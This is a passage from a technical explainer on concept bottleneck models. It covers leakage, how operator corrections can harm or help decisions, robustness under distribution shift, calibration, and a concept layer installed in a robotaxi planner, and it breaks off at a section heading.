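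The design lowered accuracy only slightly. The table compares it with an ordinary bottleneck on pairs of coloured digits, faces and birds. Concept accuracy here gives equal weight to cases where a concept is present and cases where it is absent.

| | Digits, concepts | Digits, task | Faces, concepts | Faces, task | Birds, concepts | Birds, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 99.2% | 99.6% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 89.9% | 63.6% |
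| Prototype-grounded | 99.2% | 99.7% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 63.4% |

Prototypes also make it possible to fix some errors without retraining. When Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on digits with deliberately wrong concept labels, some of its prototypes showed one digit but were labelled as another. Removing the faulty prototypes raised accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

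A prototype picture does not show which feature produced a match. One face prototype, for example, combines "heavy makeup", "no beard" and "pale skin", so a new face that matches it is likely to receive all three readings. Correlated cues can therefore remain in a prototype, though a reviewer has a better chance of noticing them. The network also compares images using its own internal representation, so images it treats as similar may not look similar to a person.

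For the bird photographs, the researchers treated each whole image as one part, so the model does not show where on the bird a feature lies. More prototypes improve accuracy but give the reviewer more to inspect, and poor segmentation can hide the relevant part. The researchers did not test whether people who study the table find the faulty entries.

### What to check for each concept

A reviewer should start with each concept's definition. The definition of "pedestrian", for example, has to make clear whether it includes a person pushing a bicycle or a face on a poster. Two people should then label the same few hundred pictures independently. If they often disagree, the definition needs to be revised before anyone can interpret the model's error rate. If a machine supplied the training labels, the reviewer should compare them with these human labels.

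Annotators should be able to record "cannot tell from this picture" as well as "present" and "absent", and the list should exclude concepts that no camera could capture. The reviewer should also find out what the display shows when the object is hidden, because an operator may mistake an inferred "yes" for an observed one.

For each concept, reviewers should look at separate error rates for missed objects and false alarms, both broken down by conditions such as darkness, distance and partial cover. The rates should also be broken down by cues the system is likely to rely on, using the four kinds of scene in the table of pedestrians and crossings. Small groups of pictures support only weak claims. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at night, a reviewer needs about 300 representative night pictures of pedestrians without a miss.

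The last check tests whether the reading depends on the part of the image that contains the object, so it doesn't apply to concepts like "dusk" that have no specific location. The reviewer removes the object, and then removes something of similar size elsewhere. Ideally, the gap is filled with plausible background, because a black patch is unlike the images the model was trained on. Only the first removal should change the reading. If "pedestrian present" stays at "yes" when the pedestrian is gone but the crossing remains, the unit should be retrained on different data or renamed.

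## Does correcting a concept correct the decision?

Correcting a concept value can make the output worse. In one case, raising a standing pedestrian's reading from 0.60 to its true value of 1 made the car brake needlessly. The effect of a correction depends on what else the operator overwrites and which parts of the model keep their old values.

### What a correction changes

A correction overwrites one or more of the concept values ĉ that the encoder produced, and the head then runs again on the edited list. The image, the encoder, the other concept values and any side channel stay the same. If glare on the lens caused two wrong values and the operator fixes only one, the other stays wrong.

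If the head receives yes-or-no values or probabilities, the operator enters 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". If it receives unbounded scores, no finite score is equivalent to exactly 1 or 0, because the function that converts a score s to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), only approaches those values. Koh and colleagues therefore used percentiles of the training scores, the 95th for "present" and the 5th for "absent", a choice they called ad hoc. Espinosa Zarlenga enters +5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%.

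The percentile rule can set the wrong value for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 3% of the training pictures, and the encoder scores all of them higher than the rest. The 95th percentile is then the score of a picture without the concept, so an operator who enters "present" gives the head a value that it learned to associate with "absent". Many road hazards are rarer than that. Fixed values of ±5 avoid this problem, but they may lie outside the range of scores the head was trained on.

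Almudévar and colleagues object to any rule that picks the replacement value by inverting the probability function. Images that contain a concept have a range of scores, and by Bayes' rule the distribution of those scores depends on how common each score is as well as on the probability it represents. Replacing a score with a single standard value also erases any other information the score encodes. In their tests on photographs, ordinary bottlenecks sometimes made more errors after several corrections. Their minimal models avoid the problem by using targets of +3 and −3, so that a correction enters a value the head was trained on. With a weak or medium penalty, these models gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected.

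Some concepts also need to change together. If an operator sets "red wing" to 1 while "black wing" stays at 1, the head receives a contradictory description of the bird. Koh and colleagues avoided this by grouping the wing-colour concepts and correcting them all at once.

Grouping does not solve every case. Even in a model with hard concepts, a complete concept list and a correct head, the first true correction can cause an error. Suppose the head counts the road users ahead by adding the readings for "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the encoder has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. The count is correctly 1. When the operator adds the missing pedestrian, the count rises to 2 and stays wrong until the operator also removes the cyclist.

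### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on the grounds that concept lists are incomplete, because labels are expensive and developers cannot foresee every concept a task will need. Generating concepts automatically does not solve this, since models that use such concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If users will not accept the loss of accuracy, some leakage is unavoidable.

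The proposed definition of benign leakage splits the representation of each concept i into two parts. C̄ᵢ is the part that a correction overwrites, and Rᵢ is the remainder. R stands for all the remainders together, Ĉ₋ᵢ for the model's representations of the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for their true values. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold at least approximately:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
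- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainder holds all the information about the output that is in the picture but not in the true concepts. In the braking example, the remainder would have to supply the missing 0.67 bits. Localisation means that the correctable part contributes as much information about the output as the true concept would. If the remainder held a second copy of "pedestrian present", the head could use that copy, and changing the displayed reading might have no effect on the output.

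Developers can train for sufficiency by adding a loss that measures the model's error after every concept has its true value:

L_int = E[−log P(y | x, with all concepts set to c)].

The reason this works is short. After a full correction, the head receives the true concepts C and the remainder R. The lowest loss that any head can then reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that corrections affect only the part meant for them and that the head is flexible enough. Training a concept embedding model with the extra loss took only about 10% longer.

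No comparable loss exists for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation arises anyway, because using the entered values is simpler for a network that has to perform well after corrections than storing the same concept again elsewhere. One experiment supports this. An ordinary network learned the bird task with L_int but without a concept-prediction loss. During training, the true values of 22 concepts repeatedly overwrote 22 of its units. Correcting those units later improved the network's output, and without corrections the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

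The main experiment compared two bird models with 22 concepts each. The leaky model also had a side channel of 500 unnamed units and was trained with L_int. The other had no side channel, and its encoder and head were trained independently.

| | Leaky model with L_int | Model without a side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two linear heads use the concepts in the same way by counting how many of their five largest weights they shared for each species. They shared 4.31 on average. Two models without a side channel, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. A leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the model that had no side channel.

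This is good evidence that a model can leak heavily, predict its concepts well and still respond to corrections, but weaker evidence about what its decisions depend on. Even if five large weights match, hundreds of small weights on unnamed units with no fixed range can add up to enough to change the decision. The 26-point difference in accuracy must come largely from information outside the 22 named concepts.

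Training with L_int also cannot preserve information that a correction overwrites. On the animal photographs with only nine concepts, ordinary joint models trained with L_int were initially more accurate than the independent model. They had stored extra information in the concept values, so their accuracy fell as corrections replaced those values. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that the two conditions describe only the concept layer. Whether corrections help also depends on how the head uses that layer.

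### How a true value can add an error

Verghese and colleagues write the intervention harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average loss after the correction and R_∅ is the average loss before it. They distinguish endpoint harm, after all the concepts have their true values, from partial harm, after only some do.

A small invented example shows how a side channel can cause this. Suppose the side channel has learned to compensate for the encoder's mistakes, so that z = y − ĉ, and the head outputs ĉ + z. Without intervention, the output is always right. For an image with c = 1 and y = 1, if the encoder wrongly predicts ĉ = 0, then z = 1 and the output is 0 + 1 = 1. If an operator corrects ĉ to 1, z stays at 1 and the output becomes 2.

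Verghese and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. For any amount of harm M, however large, and any tolerance ε, however small, there is a model that meets the localisation condition exactly and misses the sufficiency condition by less than ε, but causes more than M in harm when an operator enters the true concept value.

The proof uses one listed concept C and one unlisted factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct output is y = C + bU, where b sets how much U matters. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p. The side channel stores whether U differs from the *predicted* concept, rather than U itself, and the head recovers U by comparing the side channel's value with that prediction.

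Let b be 10, with C = 1 and U = 0, so that the right output is 1. If the encoder wrongly predicts 0, the side channel records "no difference" between that prediction and U. The head correctly infers that U is 0 and returns 0, which is off by 1. After the operator corrects the concept to 1, the side channel still records "no difference", so the head infers that U is 1 and returns 11. If the encoder errs 1% of the time, correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, although sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. A lower error rate p shrinks that gap further, and a larger b can keep the harm arbitrarily large.

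The result shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but "unlimited harm" overstates the problem. The correction doesn't change the share of wrong outputs. It makes the existing errors larger, and they can grow without limit only because squared error has no upper bound. L_int would also discourage this model, because it measures the loss after the correction, and a side channel that stored U directly would reduce that loss to zero.

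That defence works here because the model has only one concept to correct. With 50 concepts, L_int measures the state after all 50 corrections, and an operator will almost never make that many.

### Harm before the last correction

To discourage harm along the way, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonicity loss. During training, the method picks a random set S of already corrected concepts and one further concept i, and penalises any increase in the loss ℓ when i is corrected as well:

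L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ after correcting S and i − ℓ after correcting S)].

The penalty can change the side channel and the head but not the concept predictions, because the encoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by altering those predictions.

The researchers tested the method on the bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts. Each model had a side channel of 32 units, and they corrected its concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss over the test photographs rose above its starting level at any point before the last correction.

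| | L_int alone | L_int and monotonicity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, average over the lists | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Task accuracy before correction | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Squared error of the concept predictions | 0.156 | 0.146 |

L_int worked as designed when all 50 true values were entered. The loss fell by 0.0019 with it and rose by 0.0198 without it. But even with L_int, more than nine in ten orders of entering the values included a point where the result was worse than with no correction.

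The harm was common but small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species, so a rise of 0.0054 lowers a probability of 70% to about 69.6%. With the monotonicity loss, a rise of 0.0004 lowers it to 69.97%. Any rise above 0.00000001 counted as harmful, so the 91.2% includes many changes that no operator could notice.

These averages can also hide serious harm. Each one covers 2,374 test pictures, so a correction that ruins a few decisions and slightly improves the rest would look harmless. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* treats a steady rise in accuracy as evidence that its models use the concepts and leak very little, but that accuracy is also an average over pictures, and it can rise steadily while individual decisions turn from right to wrong.

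On the bird data, both kinds of harm were greater when missing concepts left more of the species information unexplained. Verghese and colleagues also ran an artificial test with only five listed concepts, so they could check all 120 possible orders. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. The monotonicity loss mainly reduced partial harm and reduced harm at the endpoint less than L_int did, so they recommend using both.

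The extra losses made the concept predictions slightly less accurate. The squared error of these predictions was 0.141 without the extra losses, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both. A developer who trains a model so that corrections work better can therefore end up with concept readings that need correcting slightly more often.

### When lower harm means less help

A month after that work, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, pointed out that harm can fall without any improvement in the corrected predictions. They add up the increases and the decreases in loss separately, so that

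loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain.

The invented figures below show why harm alone is a poor guide.

| Model | Loss before | Harm | Useful gain | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds strongly | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Responds weakly | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Starts from worse predictions | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Corrections do the most harm in the first model, which also has the best final predictions. They do little harm in the second because the operator's input barely changes its predictions. The third makes so many errors before correction that corrections rarely make it worse.

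Lai and colleagues found the weak response in breast ultrasound. Their models classified lesions as benign or malignant using six groups of concepts, such as the lesion's margin and orientation. Two specialists had labelled these concepts independently. One training method minimised the average loss over an image's possible corrections, and the other minimised the worst-case loss. The researchers applied both models' responses to the same starting predictions and compared them across 21 combinations of training and test data.

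Worst-case training reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more in all 21 combinations, so the loss after correction was always higher. In one combination, the loss was 0.18 higher, equivalent to a relative cut of about 16% in the probability of the right diagnosis. The shared starting point isolates the effect of the corrections but does not show which complete model a hospital should prefer. Before any correction, the worst-case models were slightly better on test images from their own training source.

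Lai and colleagues repeated the bird experiment of Verghese and colleagues with 80 concept lists and confirmed that the monotonicity loss reduced harm along the correction paths for every list. It also raised the models' prediction loss each time, and almost all of this increase was present before any concepts were corrected. This is compatible with the nearly unchanged accuracy that Verghese and colleagues measured, since accuracy depends only on whether the top answer is right, while prediction loss depends on how much probability the right answer receives.

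The researchers also tested corrections of one concept at a time, with the starting predictions fixed. They scaled the responses of penalised and unpenalised models so that both caused the same harm on the training source. Average harm, gain and loss then differed by less than 0.0005 between the two. For first corrections, the penalty therefore did little more than turning down the model's response would have done. The fall in harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4% is real, but it does not show that an operator's corrections became more useful.

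### Making an ordinary network respond to corrections

A model does not need a concept layer to accept corrections. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method for making corrections possible in a network that has already learned its task.

1. They train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concepts from the activations z in one of the network's layers.
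2. When a user enters concept values c′, an algorithm searches for new activations z′ that agree with those values but stay close to the original ones. It minimises λ × (the probe's error on c′) + (the distance between z and z′), where λ sets how strongly the user's values count.
3. The rest of the network runs on z′ and returns a new output.

"Intervenability" measures how well corrections work, as the average drop in the task loss after a correction. The network can be fine-tuned to increase it, by training the layers after the edited one on examples with half of the concepts corrected. The method needs few concept labels. On artificial data, corrections were still effective with about 50 labelled examples.

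Laguna and colleagues tested concept corrections on 54,276 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The task was to detect whether a scan showed any abnormal finding, and the 13 concepts included fracture, pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Corrections did not help the original networks. Fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than an ordinary concept bottleneck did. They also performed better without corrections, with an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck and 0.789 for the original networks. Bottlenecks added after training had an AUC of 0.801, but corrections helped them only slightly, not at all, or made them worse. Results were similar on 49,408 X-rays from Stanford.

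The X-ray task is favourable to corrections because a patient with a fracture or pneumonia has an abnormal finding by definition. Supplying the true values of 13 such concepts comes close to supplying the answer, and a radiologist who recognises pneumonia could override a "no finding" prediction directly.

The edits also depend on the quality of the probe. On the Boston X-rays, the probe predicted the concepts with an average AUC of only 0.744, the same as the ordinary bottleneck. Laguna and colleagues warn that a poor probe is likely to produce spurious edited activations, which may harm the network's performance. Stronger edits can also push the activations outside their usual range. On artificial data, many edited activations were already outside it when λ was 0.4, and the main experiments used 0.8.

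A network can respond well to corrections even when the displayed concepts do not mediate its decisions. Until someone intervenes, the fine-tuned network still decides through thousands of unnamed activations, and the probe's readings are a separate prediction made from them. The bird network that Espinosa Zarlenga trained without concept supervision is another example. Developers can train a model to respond to corrections, so overseers cannot treat a good response as evidence that the displayed concepts produced the original decision.

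### Which corrections to test before an operator gets the control

Tests should cover the small sets of corrections that an operator can make in the time available, starting from errors the encoder really makes. Setting every concept to its true value reveals little about the effect of these partial corrections. For 50 concepts, there are 50 single corrections, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. A developer can try them all on a large test set, because the encoder runs once per picture and only the head has to run again for each correction. Larger sets of corrections require sampling, and the samples should follow the order in which operators choose concepts. For this reason, Verghese and colleagues name their use of random orders as a limitation.

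Missed concepts and false alarms need separate tests, because changing "no" to "yes" can have a very different effect from changing "yes" to "no". Testers should group linked concepts as the display does. If one click changes the wing colour, that counts as one correction. If "pedestrian" and "cyclist" have separate buttons, the tests must include cases where the operator has pressed only one.

The tests should also include confirmations. An operator who clicks to confirm a displayed "yes" may change a soft value from 0.60 to 1, as in the braking example. The operator has added no information, so the decision should not change.

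For each set of corrections, the developer should report the loss before and after, with harm and useful gain listed separately, and the number of decisions that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Suppose 1,000 true corrections fix 60 decisions and spoil 20. That is a net improvement, but if the car no longer brakes for a pedestrian in those 20 cases, and no longer brakes for an empty crossing in most of the 60, the corrections have made the system more dangerous. The developer should therefore break down the totals by kind of error. All of these tests assume that the operator enters the truth, so mistaken corrections need separate tests.

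If correcting a concept makes the decision worse too often, retraining with L_int and the monotonicity loss may help, provided that it lowers the loss after correction and not just the harm. Until then, the display can still show the concept as a read-only value, and the operator can use a separate control to override the output or stop the system.

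## Do the readings stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions?

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Fog, a new camera or an overturned lorry can cause one. Suppose a car's perception system makes errors in 1% of clear scenes and 20% of foggy ones. If 5% of scenes are foggy, more than half of the errors occur in fog. The operator then has to catch the most errors in the conditions that the audit probably covered least.

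In unfamiliar conditions such as fog, the encoder may misread the concepts. Correcting them may not fix the decision, because the head also receives other inputs that the fog has altered.

### How leaked information spoils a correction

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first study of concept corrections under distribution shift. They describe a failure they call "leakage poisoning", in which information that bypasses the named concepts helps on familiar images but becomes corrupted on shifted ones. This corrupted information remains even after an operator corrects the concepts.

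In the two-number version of the braking system, for example, the vector for "pedestrian present" is (1, 0) when the person is standing and (1, 1) when the person is stepping out. Suppose fog lowers the reading for someone stepping out to 0.4 and also changes the second number to 0. The operator sees the person and sets the reading to 1, which corrects the only error on the display. But the second number isn't displayed and is still 0, so the correction selects the vector (1, 0) and the car drives on.

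An ordinary bottleneck can't fail this way once an operator has corrected every concept. The corrected values are constants, so the head receives the same input whether the image was clear or foggy.

The test used the bird photographs with all 112 concepts. The shift was salt-and-pepper noise, which set at most 10% of each picture's colour values, chosen at random, to their minimum or maximum. The table shows the share of species identified correctly. A post-hoc bottleneck is a concept layer added to an already trained network.

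| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 71% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69% | 84% | 4% | 84% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with a side channel | 72% | 88% | 4% | 50% |

The side channel made the post-hoc model slightly more accurate on clean pictures, but it lowered accuracy by 34 points on noisy pictures after every concept had been corrected. Concept embedding models had a similar problem. In plots of their concept vectors, those from noisy pictures stayed separate from those from clean pictures even after every concept had been set to its true value.

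The 98% figure is a best case, because the species-level labels nearly determine the answer and the simulated expert read every concept correctly despite the noise.

### How MixCEM limits the damage

The proposed remedy is the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM). For each concept, it keeps the extra information when the model's confidence is high and reduces it when confidence is low.

1. The model learns two *global* vectors, c̄⁺ for "present" and c̄⁻ for "absent". They are the same for every picture, so noise in a picture cannot alter them.
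2. From the picture x, it computes two *residual* vectors, r⁺(x) and r⁻(x), which can carry unnamed information.
3. A scoring function takes the sums of the global and residual vectors and returns the concept reading p.
4. A gate scales the residuals by the model's confidence: c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x), and likewise for c⁻. H(p) is the entropy of the reading, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1.
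5. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to p, as a concept embedding model does, and passes the result to a linear head.

A reading of 0.99 lets 92% of the residual through, while a reading of 0.60 lets through only 3%. A correction changes only the last step, selecting c⁺ or c⁻. If the model was unsure about the concept, the selected vector is close to the global one, and the correction works almost as it would in an ordinary bottleneck.

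Training adds a third term to the usual task and concept losses: the task loss when the head receives only the global vectors, selected with the true concept values. This pushes the model to store as much information about the output as possible in those vectors, which noise cannot affect. Training also removes residuals at random so that the head learns to work without them.

After training, the developer adjusts each concept's confidence with Platt scaling, a standard method for making probabilities match observed frequencies. For each concept, the developer uses a validation set to fit two numbers, a and b, that turn the raw score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)).

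In the braking example, if fog lowers the "pedestrian present" reading to 0.60, the gate makes the model discard nearly all of its information about whether the person is stepping out. That information may be corrupt, but the braking decision depends on it, and no listed concept can replace it.

### What the tests of MixCEM found

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the full bird task, animal photographs with 85 concepts, faces with six, and CIFAR-10 with 143 machine-labelled concepts. They also trained bird models with only 22 of the concepts and animal models with only nine. The table gives the accuracy of these models with fewer concepts on clean pictures, before any correction.

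| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Bottleneck with unnamed extra units | 72.1% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 74.5% | 88.7% |

On familiar pictures, MixCEM therefore keeps most of the accuracy that other models gain from unnamed information. On noisy pictures, corrections helped it far more than they helped the other leaky designs. After corrections with the short animal list, it was up to 48 points more accurate than a concept embedding model and up to 41 points more accurate than IntCEM, a version of that model trained to respond to corrections.

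The researchers also set a minimum standard for corrections, which they call bounded intervenability. After an operator corrects a set of concepts S,

accuracy of the model ≥ accuracy of the best predictor that knows only the true values in S.

A model that falls below this line would perform better if it ignored the image and used only what the operator entered. The researchers estimated the line with a separate network trained on incomplete sets of true concepts. Among the designs with a deliberate bypass, only MixCEM usually stayed near or above the line under noise. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short stretch of the face task, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels.

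Other kinds of shift gave similar results:

- **Image quality and geometry.** The researchers blurred, rotated, rescaled and downsampled the test pictures. With pictures reduced to a quarter of their size and all concepts corrected, MixCEM led the two embedding models by up to about 20 points.
- **Misleading backgrounds.** In training, each bird species appeared against one type of background, which changed in the test. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, moved from aircraft carriers to saunas. With the short concept list and all concepts corrected, MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than 10 points. With the full list and no corrections, however, several simpler designs did better than MixCEM.
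- **A new source of images.** Models trained to add handwritten digits had to add digits from photographs of house numbers. After full correction, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above that of the concept embedding model, but only 3 above that of ProbCBM.

MixCEM responds better to corrections under shift, but it is not robust. With the short bird list and before any corrections, noise in 5% of the colour values cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%. The concept embedding model's accuracy fell to 24.1%. The researchers say MixCEM may fail to block the corrupted information when the shift also makes a concept unreadable to the expert, who then cannot correct it. Like the bird network described earlier, MixCEM stayed highly responsive to corrections when trained without concept loss.

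### Accuracy on familiar images or correctability on unfamiliar ones

These results show that a bypass makes up for missing concepts on familiar images, but also lets a shift in conditions affect the decision through a path the operator cannot block. Espinosa Zarlenga lists this among the objections to the 2026 defence of benign leakage.

On the animal photographs with nine concepts, the post-hoc bottleneck without a side channel scored 76% on clean pictures and 14% on noisy ones. After someone set all nine concepts to their true values, it scored 74% on both. The concept embedding model scored 90% on clean pictures but only about 17% on noisy ones. The non-leaky post-hoc model therefore did no better than the concept embedding model under noise until someone corrected the readings.

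Even then, the benefit builds up gradually. The ordinary bird model's accuracy on noisy pictures was 14%, 38%, 78%, 92%, 97% and 98% at six points ranging from no corrections to all of them. A radiologist with a grainy but legible scan may have time to work through a list of concepts, and could reasonably prefer the non-leaky model. A driver in sudden fog can't do that, so being able to correct concepts is much less useful there than a system that slows down or hands over control in time.

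### Does low confidence warn the operator?

An operator who cannot check every reading needs to know which ones to doubt. The displayed probabilities could help if calibrated, meaning that readings of 90% are right about 90% of the time. MixCEM's gate also relies on confidence falling when an image is unfamiliar. In the experiments on noisy bird images, the entropy of the concept embedding model's readings rose, meaning that the model became less confident.

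Concept readings can become unreliable when image quality drops. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three models built on the vision-language model CLIP against ten kinds of image corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and dead pixels. On bird photographs, the most severe level of corruption cut average accuracy from 75–78% to 16–29%, and the concept with the highest standardised score changed in 89–100% of the pictures. The models still displayed a concept explanation for every answer.

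DCBM, one of the three, did not show the usual warning sign. This model converts its concept scores into shares that add up to 1, then rescales each share by its normal variation. On a set of everyday photographs, it has 2,048 concepts with nearly equal shares. In one picture of a cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the top concept's share from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The rescaled value fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the prediction changed to "American egret". Even at the harshest level, the entropy of the shares changed by less than 0.001, so a monitor based on entropy would have missed the change.

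Zhang and colleagues suggest monitoring the ranking of the concepts instead. They compared each corrupted picture with a clean copy, which a car on the road does not have, so a working monitor would need some other reference. They found that some concepts are much more stable than others. When they kept only the most stable quarter of DCBM's bird concepts and retrained the head, accuracy on moderately corrupted pictures rose from 35.1% to 44.6%. They also cite earlier studies in which small, deliberate changes to an image altered the concept readings while the output stayed the same.

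The evidence on models designed to report uncertainty is also mixed. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), ProbCBM reports higher uncertainty on bird and animal photographs when something obscures the relevant part, and higher uncertainty goes with lower accuracy. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found that, in a random sample of test images, ProbCBM often reported low uncertainty for visually unclear concepts. Both findings can be true, because uncertainty can correlate with accuracy across thousands of pictures even if ProbCBM reports low uncertainty on many of its mistakes.

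A single probability also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A reading of 0.5 could mean that the pedestrian is half hidden, or that the training images included nobody in a rain poncho. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty. Several concept predictors produce a range of probabilities, and their disagreement indicates what the model has not learned. A separate output, trained on disagreement between human annotators where such data exist, indicates ambiguity in the image. The first measure was associated with prediction errors, and the second closely tracked annotator disagreement. The researchers propose sending ambiguous cases to a person, collecting more data where the predictors disagree, and abstaining when both signals are high. However, predictors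 that learned from the same clear-weather images may still agree on the same wrong answer in fog.

Calibration on familiar data does not carry over to a shift automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a general work on fast decision models, reports that calibration tends to degrade faster than accuracy. Even a change in how common something is can cause this. Suppose "pedestrian present" is calibrated on roads where 10% of scenes contain a pedestrian, and the car then drives past a school where 35% do. If the pedestrians look the same as before, the displayed odds should be multiplied by

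(0.35/0.65) ÷ (0.10/0.90) ≈ 4.8,

so a reading of 50% should be 83%. A developer who knows the new frequency can make this adjustment. Fog changes how pedestrians look, and no such simple formula corrects for that.

Formal guarantees can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a method that sets an acceptance threshold on a calibration set, to keep the risk from unreliable machine-generated concept labels below a chosen level. The guarantee requires exchangeable samples, meaning that swapping calibration cases with new ones would not change the statistics. Images from a snowy night are not exchangeable with a calibration set collected in summer, so the guarantee would not apply to them.

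A shift can exist even before deployment. Post-hoc models often learn their concepts from a separate set of images, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* identifies the difference between that set and the task's images as a source of error. Developers should therefore check calibration on images from the deployed camera, separately for each condition. For example, they could collect the foggy scenes in which the display showed at least 95% confidence and count how many of those readings were right.

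### When the hazard is not on the list

Suppose a mattress lies in the road, and the car's concepts are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle ahead". All three readings can be a confident and correct "no", so the operator has nothing to correct and better calibration would not help. If the concept predictor and the head are trained separately, and the head receives only yes-or-no concept values, its input is the same as on an empty road, so the car drives on.

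A model with a side channel might brake if its training included similar obstacles, but the display would not show why. The unnamed information is also unreliable for new objects, as the unlisted foot shapes in the robot benchmark showed.

The encoder may also misclassify the mattress as something on the list. If "vehicle ahead" changes to "yes", the car brakes for the wrong reason. An operator who then corrects the value to "no" removes the only input making the car brake.

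Unusual readings can expose some of these cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives each class a typical yes-or-no profile of concepts and measures how far new readings lie from each profile. An input far from every profile is marked as a possible outlier. If the mattress produced readings of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, this check could flag it. If it produced 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, the readings would match the profile of an empty road almost exactly and would not trigger any rule-based alarm. To catch that case, a detector has to examine the image or the encoder's internal code, and the operator needs a brake that works without the concept list.

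## What have tests in driving systems shown?

Researchers have gone as far as installing a concept layer in a real car. Earlier, the traffic-sign model of Costa de Araujo and colleagues classified one picture at a time. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used sequences of road scenes. Its model predicted a vehicle's control commands from a layer of concepts and used the same concepts to explain what the driver or the vehicle was doing. This work left open whether a robotaxi could run such a layer without driving worse, and what the person behind the wheel would learn from it.

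### A concept layer inside a robotaxi's planner

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024; later version published in *Nature*, September 2026) presents the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, built for an experimental planner from the robotaxi company Motional. A planner is the part of a driving system that decides where the car goes next. With CW-Net installed, the car chooses its path in four steps.

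1. The perception system turns sensor data into a description of the car's surroundings.
2. A generator proposes 146 candidate trajectories, which are possible paths for the next few seconds.
3. The planner's network computes an internal code for each candidate in that scene.
4. A concept classifier turns the code into eight to ten soft values, with names such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer scores the candidate from those values, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

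In the original planner, a single reward layer computed the score directly from the internal code. CW-Net replaces that layer with the two parts in step 4. For a scene x and a candidate trajectory τ, the score becomes

score(τ) = r(g(h(x, τ))),

where h produces the internal code, g is the concept classifier and r is the new reward layer. Because the scores have to rank the candidates, each candidate needs its own concept values. "Close to cyclist" therefore depends on the path as well as on who is in the street.

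The developers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with concept labels, according to the September 2026 MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so the same few values had to both match the labels and preserve the planner's driving behavior.

CW-Net's driving metrics stayed within 1% of the original planner's. The concept readings in the preprint were much weaker, with an accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. The classifier detected about three quarters of the true occurrences of a concept, but more than three quarters of its "present" readings were false.

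These averages may not be exactly consistent with each other. But a concept with all three figures would be present in about 16% of scenes, and its reading would be wrong in half of the scenes where it was absent. A display that always showed "absent" would be right in about 84% of scenes.

### What the safety driver learned on the test track

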